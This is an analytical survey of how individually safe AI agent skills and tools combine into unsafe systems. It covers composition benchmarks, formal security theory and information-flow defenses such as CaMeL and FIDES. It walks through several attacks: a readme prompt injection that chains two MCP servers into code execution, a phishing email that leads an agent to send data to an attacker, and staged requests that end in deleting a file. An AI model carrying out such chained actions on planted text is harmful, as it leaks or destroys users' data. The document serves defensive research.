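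Even a real match means only that the capabilities needed for harm are present. The researchers therefore gave six models a fixed request to download and run a file, and varied which skills were installed. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a forbidden pair, 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and 17 of 18 with no skills.

These models had no tools and could only write a reply, so the test is weak evidence of what a working agent would do. But the result makes sense, because an agent with a command line can download a file without any skill, and the request itself was harmful. Labeling skills by capability implies that each one adds new powers, when it may only add instructions for using powers the agent already had. The missing controls in the CRIME experiments matter for the same reason.

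### SCR-Bench: one skill's output steering the next

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, which counts a combination only when something from one skill influences how the agent uses another. Its benchmark, SCR-Bench, tests this with targets, endorsements and signs of approval.

The target test has 150 cases, each pairing a skill that can only look things up with one that can take an action, such as changing access permissions. A trial succeeds if the agent takes the harmful action on the same item that the first skill found. When agents had both skills and neutral instructions, the success rate averaged 33.6% across nine models. It averaged 1.4% with only the acting skill and was zero with only the lookup skill. These baselines are low partly by definition, since a trial with one skill can hardly meet a condition that involves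 both.

Models also differed widely around the 33.6% average. Claude Opus 4.5 never completed the harmful action under neutral instructions, GPT-5.4 did so in 4.4% of trials, and DeepSeek-V4 in 91.5%. The same two skills can be nearly safe in one agent and very dangerous in another, so a marketplace can't give the pair a single risk rating that holds for every user.

In the endorsement test, the agent decides whether to install a harmful skill. Across five models, the average installation rate was 1.1% without an endorsement and 83.9% after a review skill had endorsed the harmful skill. With the endorsement, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate, at 25.2%, while the other four models were above 96%. This is an assurance gap more than a harmful combination, because the installed skill is harmful by itself and the review is wrong about it.

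The approval test is the weakest evidence about combinations of skills. Ten models decided whether to approve risky requests in 118 cases. They approved 15.7% when the surrounding text was unrelated to the decision, 27.0% when it was related, and 34.0% when another skill had also given a strongly worded assessment that stopped short of authorization. The abstract highlights the first increase, a relative rise of 71.8%, but the related text was an ordinary task description that no second skill had supplied. In a subset of 52 cases, Xie and colleagues also tested a skill that reported only plain findings. The approval rate was 18.4% with that skill, compared with 35.1% for related text alone.

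### STAC: harmless steps in a harmful order

The order of actions can matter too. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a user asks an agent to compress an important document to save space, then to delete the original because the compressed copy contains everything, and finally to clear out all compressed archives. The last request destroys the only remaining copy. If the cleanup had come first, the document would have survived. No list of capabilities would reveal the problem, because the agent needs all of these operations for routine file management.

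In STAC, each combination is a sequence of two to six tool calls in which only the last does harm. The researchers had GPT-4.1 design the sequences, test them in simulated environments such as a bank or an office, and revise any call that failed. They tried the resulting 483 cases on eight models released in 2024 and 2025, giving the attacker up to three attempts at the final step. The attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average.

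Several details of the study make this figure less alarming. The attacker is the user, or someone who has taken over the user's account, and the researchers wrote the earlier part of each conversation themselves, so the agent never had a chance to refuse the first steps. The final request also often worked without those steps. In a comparison on 390 cases, it succeeded 72.8% of the time alone and 95.1% of the time at the end of a sequence.

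Attacks also succeeded less often with real tools. In 32 tasks on working MCP servers for files and web browsing, where the attacker knew the tools but not the data behind them, prepared sequences succeeded 35.5% of the time and improvised attacks 12.5%.

A model that can see the whole conversation could in principle notice where the conversation is heading. The researchers told GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each action in light of everything said so far. This cut the attack's success rate on the first attempt from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt the rate had risen back to 86.7%.

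### Anthropic's Git and Filesystem servers

The security company Cyata found that two of Anthropic's official MCP servers can do harm together. The Git server lets an agent work with projects managed by Git, the standard version-control program, and the Filesystem server lets it read and write files. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* describes an attack that starts with a prompt injection, for example in a project's readme file. The model then uses the Git server to turn an ordinary folder into a Git project, and the Filesystem server to write that project's settings. Git has a legitimate feature that runs a command from these settings when someone adds a file, so the next time the agent adds one, Git runs the attacker's command.

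The attack used a bug in the Git server. A user could configure the server for one project, but it never checked that later requests stayed within that project, and it would create a new project in any folder. Another flaw let an attacker overwrite files without the Filesystem server. The Git server was unsafe on its own, although TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws* quotes Cyata as saying that each server "might look safe in isolation". The case is best described as a flawed component that became much more dangerous when combined with a sound one.

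The bug may not have been essential. The last steps rely on an ordinary Git feature, so they might also work in a project that both servers have permission to change. Cyata doesn't address this, but it advises users to review which servers they run together, even after updating.

The attack did not require the Filesystem server either, because many AI code editors can write files themselves. Cyata notes that most setups had one method or the other. A check of only the installed servers would have missed the version of the attack that used the editor.

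Cyata first reported the missing folder check in June 2025, but Anthropic did not initially accept the report. It reopened the case in July, after Cyata had shown that the attack could run code, and released a fix in December. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) dates the public disclosure to January 20. TechRadar reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. The severity of the same missing check was much easier to see once Cyata had combined it with another tool.

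### Checking combinations before installation

A marketplace could try to test every combination in advance. A collection of *n* skills has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so for 4,000 skills the number is

4,000 × 3,999 / 2 = 7,998,000.

At one minute each, testing every pair would take one machine about 15 years. A large company could spread that over many machines, but there are also 10.7 billion sets of three, which would take one machine about 20,000 years. Counting each order separately doubles the number of pairs and multiplies the number of sets of three by six. ClawHub alone, with at least 85,130 skills, has about 3.6 billion pairs. The results would also depend on the model and the prompt, and the tests would need repeating whenever a skill changed.

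Individual users have far fewer combinations to check, since someone with 20 skills who installs another creates only 20 new pairs. SkillReact includes a checker for this case that pools the capabilities of everything installed and looks for forbidden sets. It takes less than a millisecond and covers groups of three or more skills as well as pairs.

The harder problem is making the warnings useful. Human reviewers judged roughly four in five of SkillReact's matches false. The pooled check also reports a forbidden set only if the user's existing skills didn't already contain it between them. Since 57% of the skills contain a forbidden set alone, a user with a varied collection could soon have all ten sets, and the check would then produce no more warnings. A second mode lists every matching pair, but if the 22% rate held for a user's collection, a new skill would match four or five of 20 installed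 skills, so nearly every installation would bring several warnings.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents KnotScryer, a tool that is much more selective. It links two skills only if the agent can see the first skill's output and supply the second skill's input, and the output and input have compatible types. It then looks for paths that carry private or untrusted data to a dangerous action, and uses a language model to judge whether a plausible task would connect the steps. Among 13,598 skills that ClawHub had labeled clean, it found 612 risky chains.

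The KnotScryer tests use a more realistic attacker than CRIME does, one who controls only outside text that a skill might read, such as an email or a web page. The attacks worked 79.2% of the time on average across nine pairings of agent and model, with up to two tries each. In one demonstration, a user asked an agent to check their email and "handle what's needed". A phishing message contained a request to send audit information to the attacker using another installed skill, and the agent did so. When the researchers uninstalled the sending skill, the agent refused. This is only one case, but it is good evidence that the second skill mattered. The tests don't show how many people have both skills installed.

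Cisco's scanner, which checks one skill at a time, had rated at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains and every skill safe in only 84. But a warning about one skill doesn't identify which other skill makes it dangerous.

KnotScryer probably misses many chains. Among 1,062 popular skills, it found 13, all of which worked in at least one agent. A cruder method, which links skills by broad risk labels, produced 829,462 links among the same skills. Li and colleagues tested a random sample of 500 of these links, and the share that worked ranged from 1.6% to 40.8%, depending on the agent. Even at the lowest rate, about 13,000 of the links would work. In some of these, the agent may have simply obeyed the planted text without needing both skills, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The researchers don't claim to have found every chain, and a set of skills that KnotScryer doesn't flag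 could easily be unsafe. KnotScryer also doesn't track data that passes through environment variables or shared files, so it might miss the Environment Loader and Webhook Sender pair.

Checks on pairs can also miss effects that need more skills. *SkillFuzz* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the plan an agent writes with a set of skills to the plan it writes without them, which a marketplace can do without running the skills. When the researchers ran the 98 combinations that looked riskiest, the predicted side effect appeared in 80.6%. Severe departures from the original plan were rare with one skill but occurred in 66.5% of plans with five. A changed plan is not necessarily harmful, because skills are supposed to change plans. One combination made an unrequested audio version of a PDF, which is merely annoying, while another sent a user's audio to an outside company. But the results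 suggest that approving every pair in a set of five would not establish that the set is safe.

These tools are therefore better at finding combinations to block than at certifying combinations as safe. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent could hide one skill of a known risky chain while the other is in use, which would let the user keep both. This covers only known chains, and it may not help if the agent can do the hidden skill's job with its built-in tools. A rule about the action itself, such as asking the user before sending data to a new address, would also cover untested pairs.

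## Formal results on when safe parts make a safe whole

Experiments with pairs of skills can find harmful combinations but can't rule out untested ones, whereas a mathematical proof covers every case that fits its assumptions. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a very short proof that safe components can form an unsafe system, and describes how to check a particular system. Older work in computer security and cryptography identifies conditions under which safe parts do make a safe whole.

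### Capabilities that do harm only together

Spera describes a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, each with preconditions and results. A rule fires only when all its preconditions are in the set, and it then adds its results to the set without removing the preconditions.

The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the system can reach from *A*. The computation starts with *A*, adds the results of every rule whose preconditions are all present, and repeats until nothing new appears. In one of Spera's examples, a travel assistant starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels, and those searches together with the profile let it optimize the price. After five rounds the closure contains 12 capabilities, including selling a discounted package, which requires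 a flight booking, a hotel booking and insurance.

Suppose a system has three capabilities: read secrets (*r*), send data (*s*) and leak secrets (*k*). Its only rule is {*r*, *s*} → {*k*}, and *k* is forbidden. A set of capabilities is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden.

cl({*r*}) = {*r*}

cl({*s*}) = {*s*}

cl({*r*, *s*}) = {*r*, *s*, *k*}

An agent that can only read secrets lacks *s*, and an agent that can only send data lacks *r*, so neither fires the rule and both are safe. Together they have both preconditions, so the rule fires and the leak becomes reachable. This example is enough to prove Spera's central theorem, that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

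Every part of a safe set does have to be safe, because removing capabilities can only shrink the closure. Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for skills. They represent what a skill can do as all the ordered sequences of its capabilities. A skill with two capabilities has four sequences: each capability alone, and both in either order. Two such skills with no capability in common have 64 sequences between them, of which only eight belong to a single skill. If all 64 are harmless, each skill is safe, but someone who vets the skills separately examines only the eight.

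Both results assume that adding a component never takes an ability away, but some real components do. For example, a system may be safe only because it has a filter that blocks outgoing data. So the one-way implication doesn't justify removing a safeguard from a system that has tested well.

### Checking a particular set

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if it loses any one of its capabilities. In the example, {*r*, *s*} is one, and the forbidden capability alone is trivially another. Every unsafe set contains at least one minimal unsafe set, which can be found by removing capabilities until removing any other would make the set safe. This gives Spera's criterion that a coalition, meaning a group of agents that pool their capabilities, is unsafe exactly when the pool contains a minimal unsafe set. SkillReact's ten forbidden sets are a handmade list of such sets.

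To check one coalition, the checker pools the capabilities, computes the closure and looks for anything forbidden. This takes time roughly proportional to the combined length of the lists of capabilities and rules, and it covers groups of every size at once. Testing all pairs of 4,000 skills, by comparison, would take nearly eight million runs. But the check is only possible if somebody has already written down the rules, and much of the purpose of testing the pairs is to discover them.

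Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take a lot of computation. Suppose a harm has 20 preconditions, and either of two tools can supply each one. Choosing one tool for each precondition gives 2²⁰ minimal unsafe sets, just over a million, from only 40 tools. Spera suggests computing the list once in advance and comparing each new coalition with it. The list could help a designer see what to avoid, but checking a coalition doesn't require it, since one closure computation gives the same answer.

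Two other claims in the paper are wrong, though neither error affects the central theorem. The first concerns how hard it is to check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set. This takes one closure computation for the whole set and one with each capability left out in turn, so a set of 20 needs 21. Spera states that the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that nobody knows a fast general method for it. There can still be too many minimal unsafe sets to list. Spera also claims that additional capabilities bring diminishing returns, and uses this to support a simple method of choosing which ones to acquire. The three-capability example contradicts this, because *s* adds one capability to an empty set but two to a set that contains *r*.

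### What follows for real agents

Spera concedes that the underlying mathematics is not new. Logic programming had the same structure by 1976, and security researchers have studied for decades how people combine small privileges into larger ones. The paper's contribution is to apply the idea to agents and their tools.

The paper also contrasts its rules with ordinary graphs, in which each arrow means that one capability is enough to provide another. There, a combined set can reach only what one of its parts could already reach, so the union of two safe sets is always safe. But a designer can add an auxiliary node that becomes active only when *r* and *s* are both present. Spera excludes these nodes because they are not genuine capabilities, so the contrast depends on what counts as a capability. The arrows in KnotScryer's graph instead show where data can move between skills, and KnotScryer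 found hundreds of risky chains.

A more important limitation is that the closure includes everything that could happen if every available rule fired, however unlikely. In the CRIME experiments, unmodified pairs of skills that had the necessary capabilities caused harm in only 17% of trials with harmless prompts.

The result also depends on the list of rules. If nobody has written down that Git can run a command from a project's settings file, the closure will omit it and the system may look safe. If the capabilities are defined too broadly, most components will look dangerous. SkillReact, for example, found a forbidden set in 57% of individual skills.

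Spera also looked at 900 trajectories, which are records of multi-step tasks, from two public benchmarks of tool use. Of these, 42.6% contained a conjunctive dependency, meaning a step that needed several capabilities together (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). Comparing prices after searching for both flights and hotels would count. The study didn't mark any capability in these tasks as forbidden or look for harm, so the figures don't measure how often the tasks were dangerous. They do suggest that a realistic model of agents needs rules with several preconditions. The figures are provisional because a program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and Spera had not yet run the planned checks on two other benchmarks.

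### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) proposed a definition that shows where information goes, which a list of capabilities doesn't. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. According to SRI, the research institute where they worked, the definition became a formal basis for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy.

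To make the definition exact, let *w* be any sequence of commands that users give a system, and let out(*u*, *w*) be what user *u* sees afterwards. Let *w*₋G be the same sequence without the commands from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every *w*,

out(*u*, *w*) = out(*u*, *w*₋G).

The definition also works for a set of commands instead of a group of users. Suppose a file did not exist at the start, and the commands that create and edit it must not interfere with a particular user. The system must then report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done with it.

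EchoLeak violated noninterference, because the attacker's server would have received a different request if the employees had never put confidential material into the company's files. A designer could also apply the definition in the opposite direction, by requiring that text from strangers have no effect on which commands an agent runs. Prompt injection would violate that requirement.

### Two secure machines that leak when connected

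Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies to systems whose inputs determine their outputs. Ian Sutherland later proposed deducibility security, a property that also covers systems that can respond to the same inputs in different ways. It requires that an outsider can never use what they see to rule out any possible sequence of secret inputs.

The computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each have this property but lose it when connected. A 1996 report he coauthored for the US Air Force, *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues), explains this with two machines.

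Machine A sends and receives secret messages. At some point it publicly outputs "stop", and then announces whether the number of secret messages before that was odd or even. A can send secret messages of its own at any time, so an outsider who sees "odd" can't tell whether A received a message or sent one.

Machine B does the same, except that it receives "stop" instead of producing it. When the machines are connected so that each one's secret outputs go to the other and A's "stop" goes to B, both count every message that passes between them. If no secret message arrives from anywhere else, the counts are equal, so both machines output "odd" or both output "even". If one outputs "odd" and the other "even", the outsider learns that at least one secret message came from elsewhere, which neither machine alone would have revealed.

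The textbook chapter *Multilevel Security* has an example with a much larger leak. A device takes two secret inputs, *H*₁ and *H*₂, and encrypts them with a random string *R*. It publishes the encrypted result *L* and sends *R* out through a secret channel. The encryption uses XOR, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Applying the same string twice therefore cancels it out. The public output is

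*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*.

Without *R*, this looks random and reveals nothing about the inputs. But suppose someone connects the secret output back to the second input, so that *H*₂ = *R*. Then

*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*₁,

and the device publishes its other secret input in full. The secret channel carried only secret data to a place that was allowed to receive it, so a check of that connection alone might have found nothing wrong.

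### Restrictiveness and feedback

McCullough's remedy was a stronger property, restrictiveness. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, argues for it partly because it survives connection. To define it, divide a machine's internal state into a public part and a secret part. A restrictive machine meets three requirements:

1. It accepts any input at any time, so that a refusal can't reveal anything.
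2. Its public part changes only in response to public inputs, and in a way that doesn't depend on secrets.
3. If two states have the same public part, any public output possible from one is possible from the other, and the public parts can still match afterwards.

Machine B is not restrictive, because a secret message just before "stop" changes what it announces.

Connecting restrictive machines produces a restrictive system. In outline, the proof for two machines, A and B, compares two runs of the combined system that start with the same public information but different secrets. Whatever A does in one run, it can do something in the other that looks the same publicly. B then receives the same public messages in both runs, so its public part also stays the same, and the same reasoning applies to B's replies. However long the machines exchange messages, an outsider can't use the public outputs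 to rule out either set of secrets.

Not all the components have to be trustworthy. Brackin and colleagues point out that an unverified program, even a malicious one, is harmless in such a system if it can receive information only from its own level of secrecy or below and send it only to its own level or above. The guarantee then depends on the software that enforces those limits rather than on the program's behavior.

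*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (McLean, 1994) compares how several information-flow properties hold up when systems run side by side, when one feeds the next, and when their outputs return to them as inputs. The properties generally survive the first two arrangements, but the third, feedback, breaks many of them. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proves that noninterference survives connection without feedback, as McCullough had conjectured, and gives a method of preserving it with feedback. The feedback case matters for agents because the result of every tool call returns to the model, which uses it to choose the next one.

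McLean also shows that making a design more specific can destroy its security. A version of machine A that never sent secret messages of its own would still fit A's description, which allows such messages but doesn't require them. But its announcement would reveal whether it had received an odd number of messages. An update can therefore make a component unsafe even if the component still meets its specification.

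### Universal composability

Cryptographers have a more general positive result. *A unified framework for analyzing security of protocols* (Canetti, 2000) introduced a framework in which a protocol stays secure no matter what other protocols run alongside it. A later version is called *Universally Composable Security*.

The method compares a real protocol with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trusted party does the work. For private messaging, the trusted party might be a courier who delivers each message and lets an eavesdropper learn only its length. The real protocol is secure if, for every attack on it, some attack on the imaginary version looks the same from outside. "Looks the same" means that an outside program has almost no chance of telling the two versions apart, even if it chooses all the inputs, sees all the outputs and cooperates with the attacker.

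Suppose a payment system is secure when it uses the imaginary courier. By the universal composition theorem, it stays secure when its designer replaces the courier with a real protocol that passes the test. If the replacement made a new kind of theft possible, the payment system and the attacker would together be an outside program that could tell the real protocol from the imaginary courier by whether the theft occurred. The test rules out any such program.

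The theorem preserves only the guarantees of the idealized version. An ideal courier who delivers every message will also deliver a stolen password, and so will a perfectly secure encrypted connection. Such encryption wouldn't have prevented EchoLeak, because the attacker's server was at one end of the connection.

### Which conditions agents fail to meet

The positive results have different assumptions, but most of them require something that language-model agents lack.

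| Condition | Language-model agents |
|---|---|
| An exact definition of what each component may do | Feasible for a narrow tool, but nobody has one for "summarize this email helpfully" |
| A proof that covers every input | Tests cover a sample, and attackers look for exceptions |
| Correct labels on information, such as secret or public | Models mix their inputs, and most agent software keeps poor records of where text came from |
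| No communication outside the modeled channels | Agents share files, and displaying an image can contact a server |
| Components that stay as they were when someone proved them secure | Models, skills and servers change after approval |
| Acceptance of any input at any time (for restrictiveness) | Mostly met, since a model will respond to almost any text |

Cryptographers also use a much stricter standard of proof, allowing a chance of failure so small that repeated attempts don't help an attacker. In the prompt-injection test that Anthropic commissioned, the lowest attack success rate was 0.09%, which is excellent for a language model but still high enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile.

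Several of these failures are in the software around the model, where programmers can address them by labeling data, closing unneeded channels and pinning versions. They can't make the model itself restrictive, because any part of its output may depend on any part of its input. But they can treat it as an unverified program of the kind Brackin and colleagues allow, and assume that its output is as secret as the most secret input it has read and as unreliable as the least reliable one. Systems that enforce information-flow rules around a model do this.

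### Why trust is not transitive

Proofs are rarely available for a whole chain, so people often rely on trust instead. *Why isn't trust transitive?* (Christianson and Harbison, 1997) argues against the common assumption that if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A can trust C. It objects that B can then add to the things A relies on without A intending it. A may have good reasons for trusting B to write software, but those reasons may not show that B chooses suppliers well.

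Columbia University's lecture slide *Transitive Trust* appears to take the opposite position, stating that A does trust C in this situation, often without knowing it. The disagreement is mostly about the word "trust". A's reasons for confidence in B don't extend to C, but A is often still exposed to harm if C fails. People who installed the tampered LiteLLM releases in March were exposed to a failure in Trivy, though many had probably never heard of Trivy.

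*Living in an impossible world* (Christianson, 2013) argues that a system is better the less it requires users to trust. In the analysis of security protocols, trust usually stands in for certain knowledge, and nobody needs it where there is no risk. Involuntary transitivity is harmful because it takes away people's control over their risks, and sometimes even their knowledge of them. Reducing the need for trust is a better goal for designers than trying to increase trust at every link. If LiteLLM's build had kept its publishing tokens out of reach of the Trivy scanner, it would have had less need to trust Trivy.

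### Averages, minimums and what both leave out

Some designers try to put numbers on trust and combine them. Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, proposed a system that gives an agent permissions only while its combined score is high enough. It scores five layers of trust in a single agent: the reliability of its knowledge, its behavior, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability and its institutional governance. It combines them with a generalized mean,

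*M*ₚ = (*w*₁*t*₁ᵖ + *w*₂*t*₂ᵖ + … + *w*ₙ*t*ₙᵖ)^(1/*p*),

where the *t*s are the scores and the *w*s are weights that add up to 1. With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary weighted average. As *p* becomes more negative, low scores count for more, and in the limit *M*ₚ equals the lowest score. This limit is the weakest-link rule.

The formula also works for four components in a chain, though the paper doesn't use it that way. Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, with equal weights.

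| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Average (*p* = 1) | 0.75 |
| *p* = −1 | 0.60 |
| *p* = −6, as in the paper's simulation | 0.38 |
| Minimum (*p* → −∞) | 0.30 |

If the permission requires a score of 0.55, the chain qualifies under the average but not under the minimum. The minimum is better when every component has to work, since three good components can't make up for a bad one. Adding more components with high scores also raises the average without fixing the bad one.

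Nipu and colleagues add a discount for layers that depend on one another. If a layer that scores 0.9 depends fully on one that scores 0.3, it counts as 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The system recalculates the scores after every interaction and withdraws permissions when the scores fall too low. In a simulation, an agent's knowledge became unreliable while its behavior stayed agreeable, and the system withdrew the agent's high-risk permission after an average of 3.1 steps.

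This is evidence that the formulas do what the researchers intended, but it doesn't show that the system would protect a real agent. The simulation contained no language model, and each layer had a check that gave informative signals about its reliability. The paper doesn't report how often the system withdrew permissions from honest agents. Three steps can also be too many, because an agent with an excellent record can leak a company's files the first time it reads a malicious email, and its score will fall only afterwards, if at all.

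Even a perfect score for each component would not solve the problem of harmful combinations. Suppose four components each deserve a score of 0.99 because they behave as described 99% of the time. The average, the minimum, and the generalized mean for every value of *p* are all 0.99. Multiplying the scores, as if the failures were independent, gives 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. All of these results would be high even if the combination were harmful.

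One set of four components might convert units, check spelling, sort lists and draw charts, while another reads strangers' email, reads private files, writes web addresses and loads images. If all eight components deserve a trust score of 0.99, any formula that uses only the scores must give both sets the same result. But the second set has everything needed for a leak like EchoLeak, which happens while all four components are working correctly. A stricter formula doesn't help, because the scores don't record what the components can do together. A safety check would need information about what each component can read, where it can send data and whose text can influence it.

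## Tracking where data came from: CaMeL, FIDES and AGATE

Trust scores leave out what an agent has read and where it can send data, but the software around the model can record both. Several recent systems record where each piece of an agent's data came from and check that record before the agent acts. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes this method, in which the software labels incoming data, for example as untrusted or confidential, and passes those labels on to anything the agent derives from it. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with a policy and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

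The check does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. Even if an agent followed the instructions in every malicious email it read, the software would still stop it from sending the payroll file to a stranger, provided the labels and the policy are right. Microsoft advises designers to assume that a prompt injection or a model's mistake can make the agent do anything it is able to do for its user.

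### Object capabilities

Limiting what a confused program can do is an old idea. Mark Miller's 2006 dissertation, *Robust Composition*, develops the capabilities that Hardy recommended into a general way to build software from parts that don't fully trust one another. In an object-capability system, one part of a program (an object) can act on another only if it holds a reference to that object. It may start out with the reference, get it by creating the other object, or receive it from an object that already has one. Objects can't forge references, so a designer can trace the references to find the most that any object could do.

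Miller illustrates the benefit with two ways of copying a file. The usual copy program receives two file names and opens the files itself, so it has to run with the user's authority over all their files. Alternatively, the user's command shell can open the two files and pass only those to a simpler program. This program copies just as well, and if it were malicious, it could damage only the copy.

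This would have kept LiteLLM's publishing tokens away from its scanner, but it helps less when a task requires a dangerous combination. An agent that sends documents needs access to a document and a way to send it, and a stranger's text may still influence where the document goes. CaMeL and FIDES therefore also track where data came from.

### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL is a 2025 design from Google DeepMind. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it using a user's request to send Bob the document he asked for in the last meeting. The user adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the document's name. Suppose an attacker has edited those notes.

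CaMeL uses two models. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it. To extract the name and address, it calls an isolated model, which reads the notes but has no tools. The isolated model may follow the attacker's text, but it can only return a value to the program. Because the planning model never receives the notes, the attacker can't add a step such as forwarding the user's mailbox.

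Willison had proposed this division of labor in 2023 under the name Dual LLM. The CaMeL paper points out that in this design an attacker can still make the isolated model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then run exactly as planned but send the document to the wrong person.

To prevent this, CaMeL runs the program in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its source and who may read it. Values derived from other values inherit their tags, so the address is still tagged as coming from the notes. A policy might allow email only to trusted recipients. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, CaMeL sends the document. If not, it can ask the user for approval first.

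The address has the same tags whether it is Bob's or the attacker's. If Bob is not on the list, the user is asked the same question in both cases and has to recognize an address they had asked the assistant to look up. The policy does at least ensure that the user is asked before the document is sent.

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks and completed a comparable share of tasks. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, however, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that defenses of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They also consider the usual comparison with undefended agents unfair, because it counts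 a task as failed if the policy blocks a step that a user could have approved, while the undefended agent may do anything without asking.

CaMeL has particular trouble with requests such as "do what this email asks", because the planning model has to write the program without seeing the email. The CaMeL paper also says that prompt injection is not fully solved, since somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and users may tire of approving exceptions. Willison considers CaMeL the first credible defense of its kind, but he is nervous about any system that makes users think about security policies.

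### Labels and policies in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it:

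readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

Microsoft gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some emails. One, from Priya, contains early sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to see them. An agent that has read both emails could easily include the figures in its reply to Marco. Under FIDES, the reply's permitted readers are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without approval.

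FIDES enforces two main policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision or its details.
- The agent may send data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Developers can apply either or both policies to a tool, and can relax them for particular inputs. For instance, the policy for a messaging tool might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted message text.

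The main difficulty is that labels spread. After the model reads one untrusted email, the software has to treat everything the model writes as untrusted. FIDES reduces this spread by storing untrusted text in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool or have an isolated model summarize it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, so its model can also open the variable and read the text, but FIDES then restricts the model's later actions more tightly.

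FIDES can also limit how much information the isolated model can return. Suppose a user wants the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails contains a meeting request. The isolated model can answer only yes or no, which is too little to carry an attacker's instructions, so a policy can let the agent continue. An attacker could still cause a wrong answer, and a false yes might put a fake meeting in the calendar.

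### How FIDES did on AgentDojo

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 20 times against an agent that removed unneeded tools before starting, and 21 times against FIDES with its policies switched off. Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks with the policies on.

That zero depends on nearly ideal labels, because the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that an AgentDojo attack uses, and a company deploying FIDES has no list of such fields. The zero also excludes a few cases that the benchmark scored as successful attacks. In some, the policies had blocked the action. In others, the policies allowed it, as with a Slack message that contained no link or confidential information, or the attack had changed only the wording of a text.

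The table shows the share of tasks GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking.

| Tasks | No protection | Policies without hidden variables | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked, but FIDES still completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variables or opening them needlessly. FIDES did better with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, and its lead over an agent with policies alone grew from 8 percentage points with GPT-4o to 16 with o1. Today's models would probably do better still. Another part of the loss is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks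 require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policies are meant to prevent.

In one task, the agent succeeded for the wrong reason. The user had asked it to change their password if there had been a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large payment and changed the password without opening the variable that contained the payment's description. The policy allowed this because no untrusted text had influenced the decision. Labels record whose text affected an action, so a policy based on them can't check whether the action was sensible.

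FIDES also does not guarantee full noninterference. It blocks direct flows of confidential data to the wrong people, but someone who can observe which tools the agent uses might still infer something about that data. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because an agent that had read anything confidential could then take almost no action that an outsider might observe.

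### Asking the user about exceptions

When a policy blocks a legitimate action, somebody has to approve an exception. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia on top of FIDES to make this happen less often. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies, so the model can look for a route that won't need approval. It also lets the user endorse a piece of data once, such as an email containing ten chores, instead of approving each action that depends on it.

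In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals. FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES on the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks.

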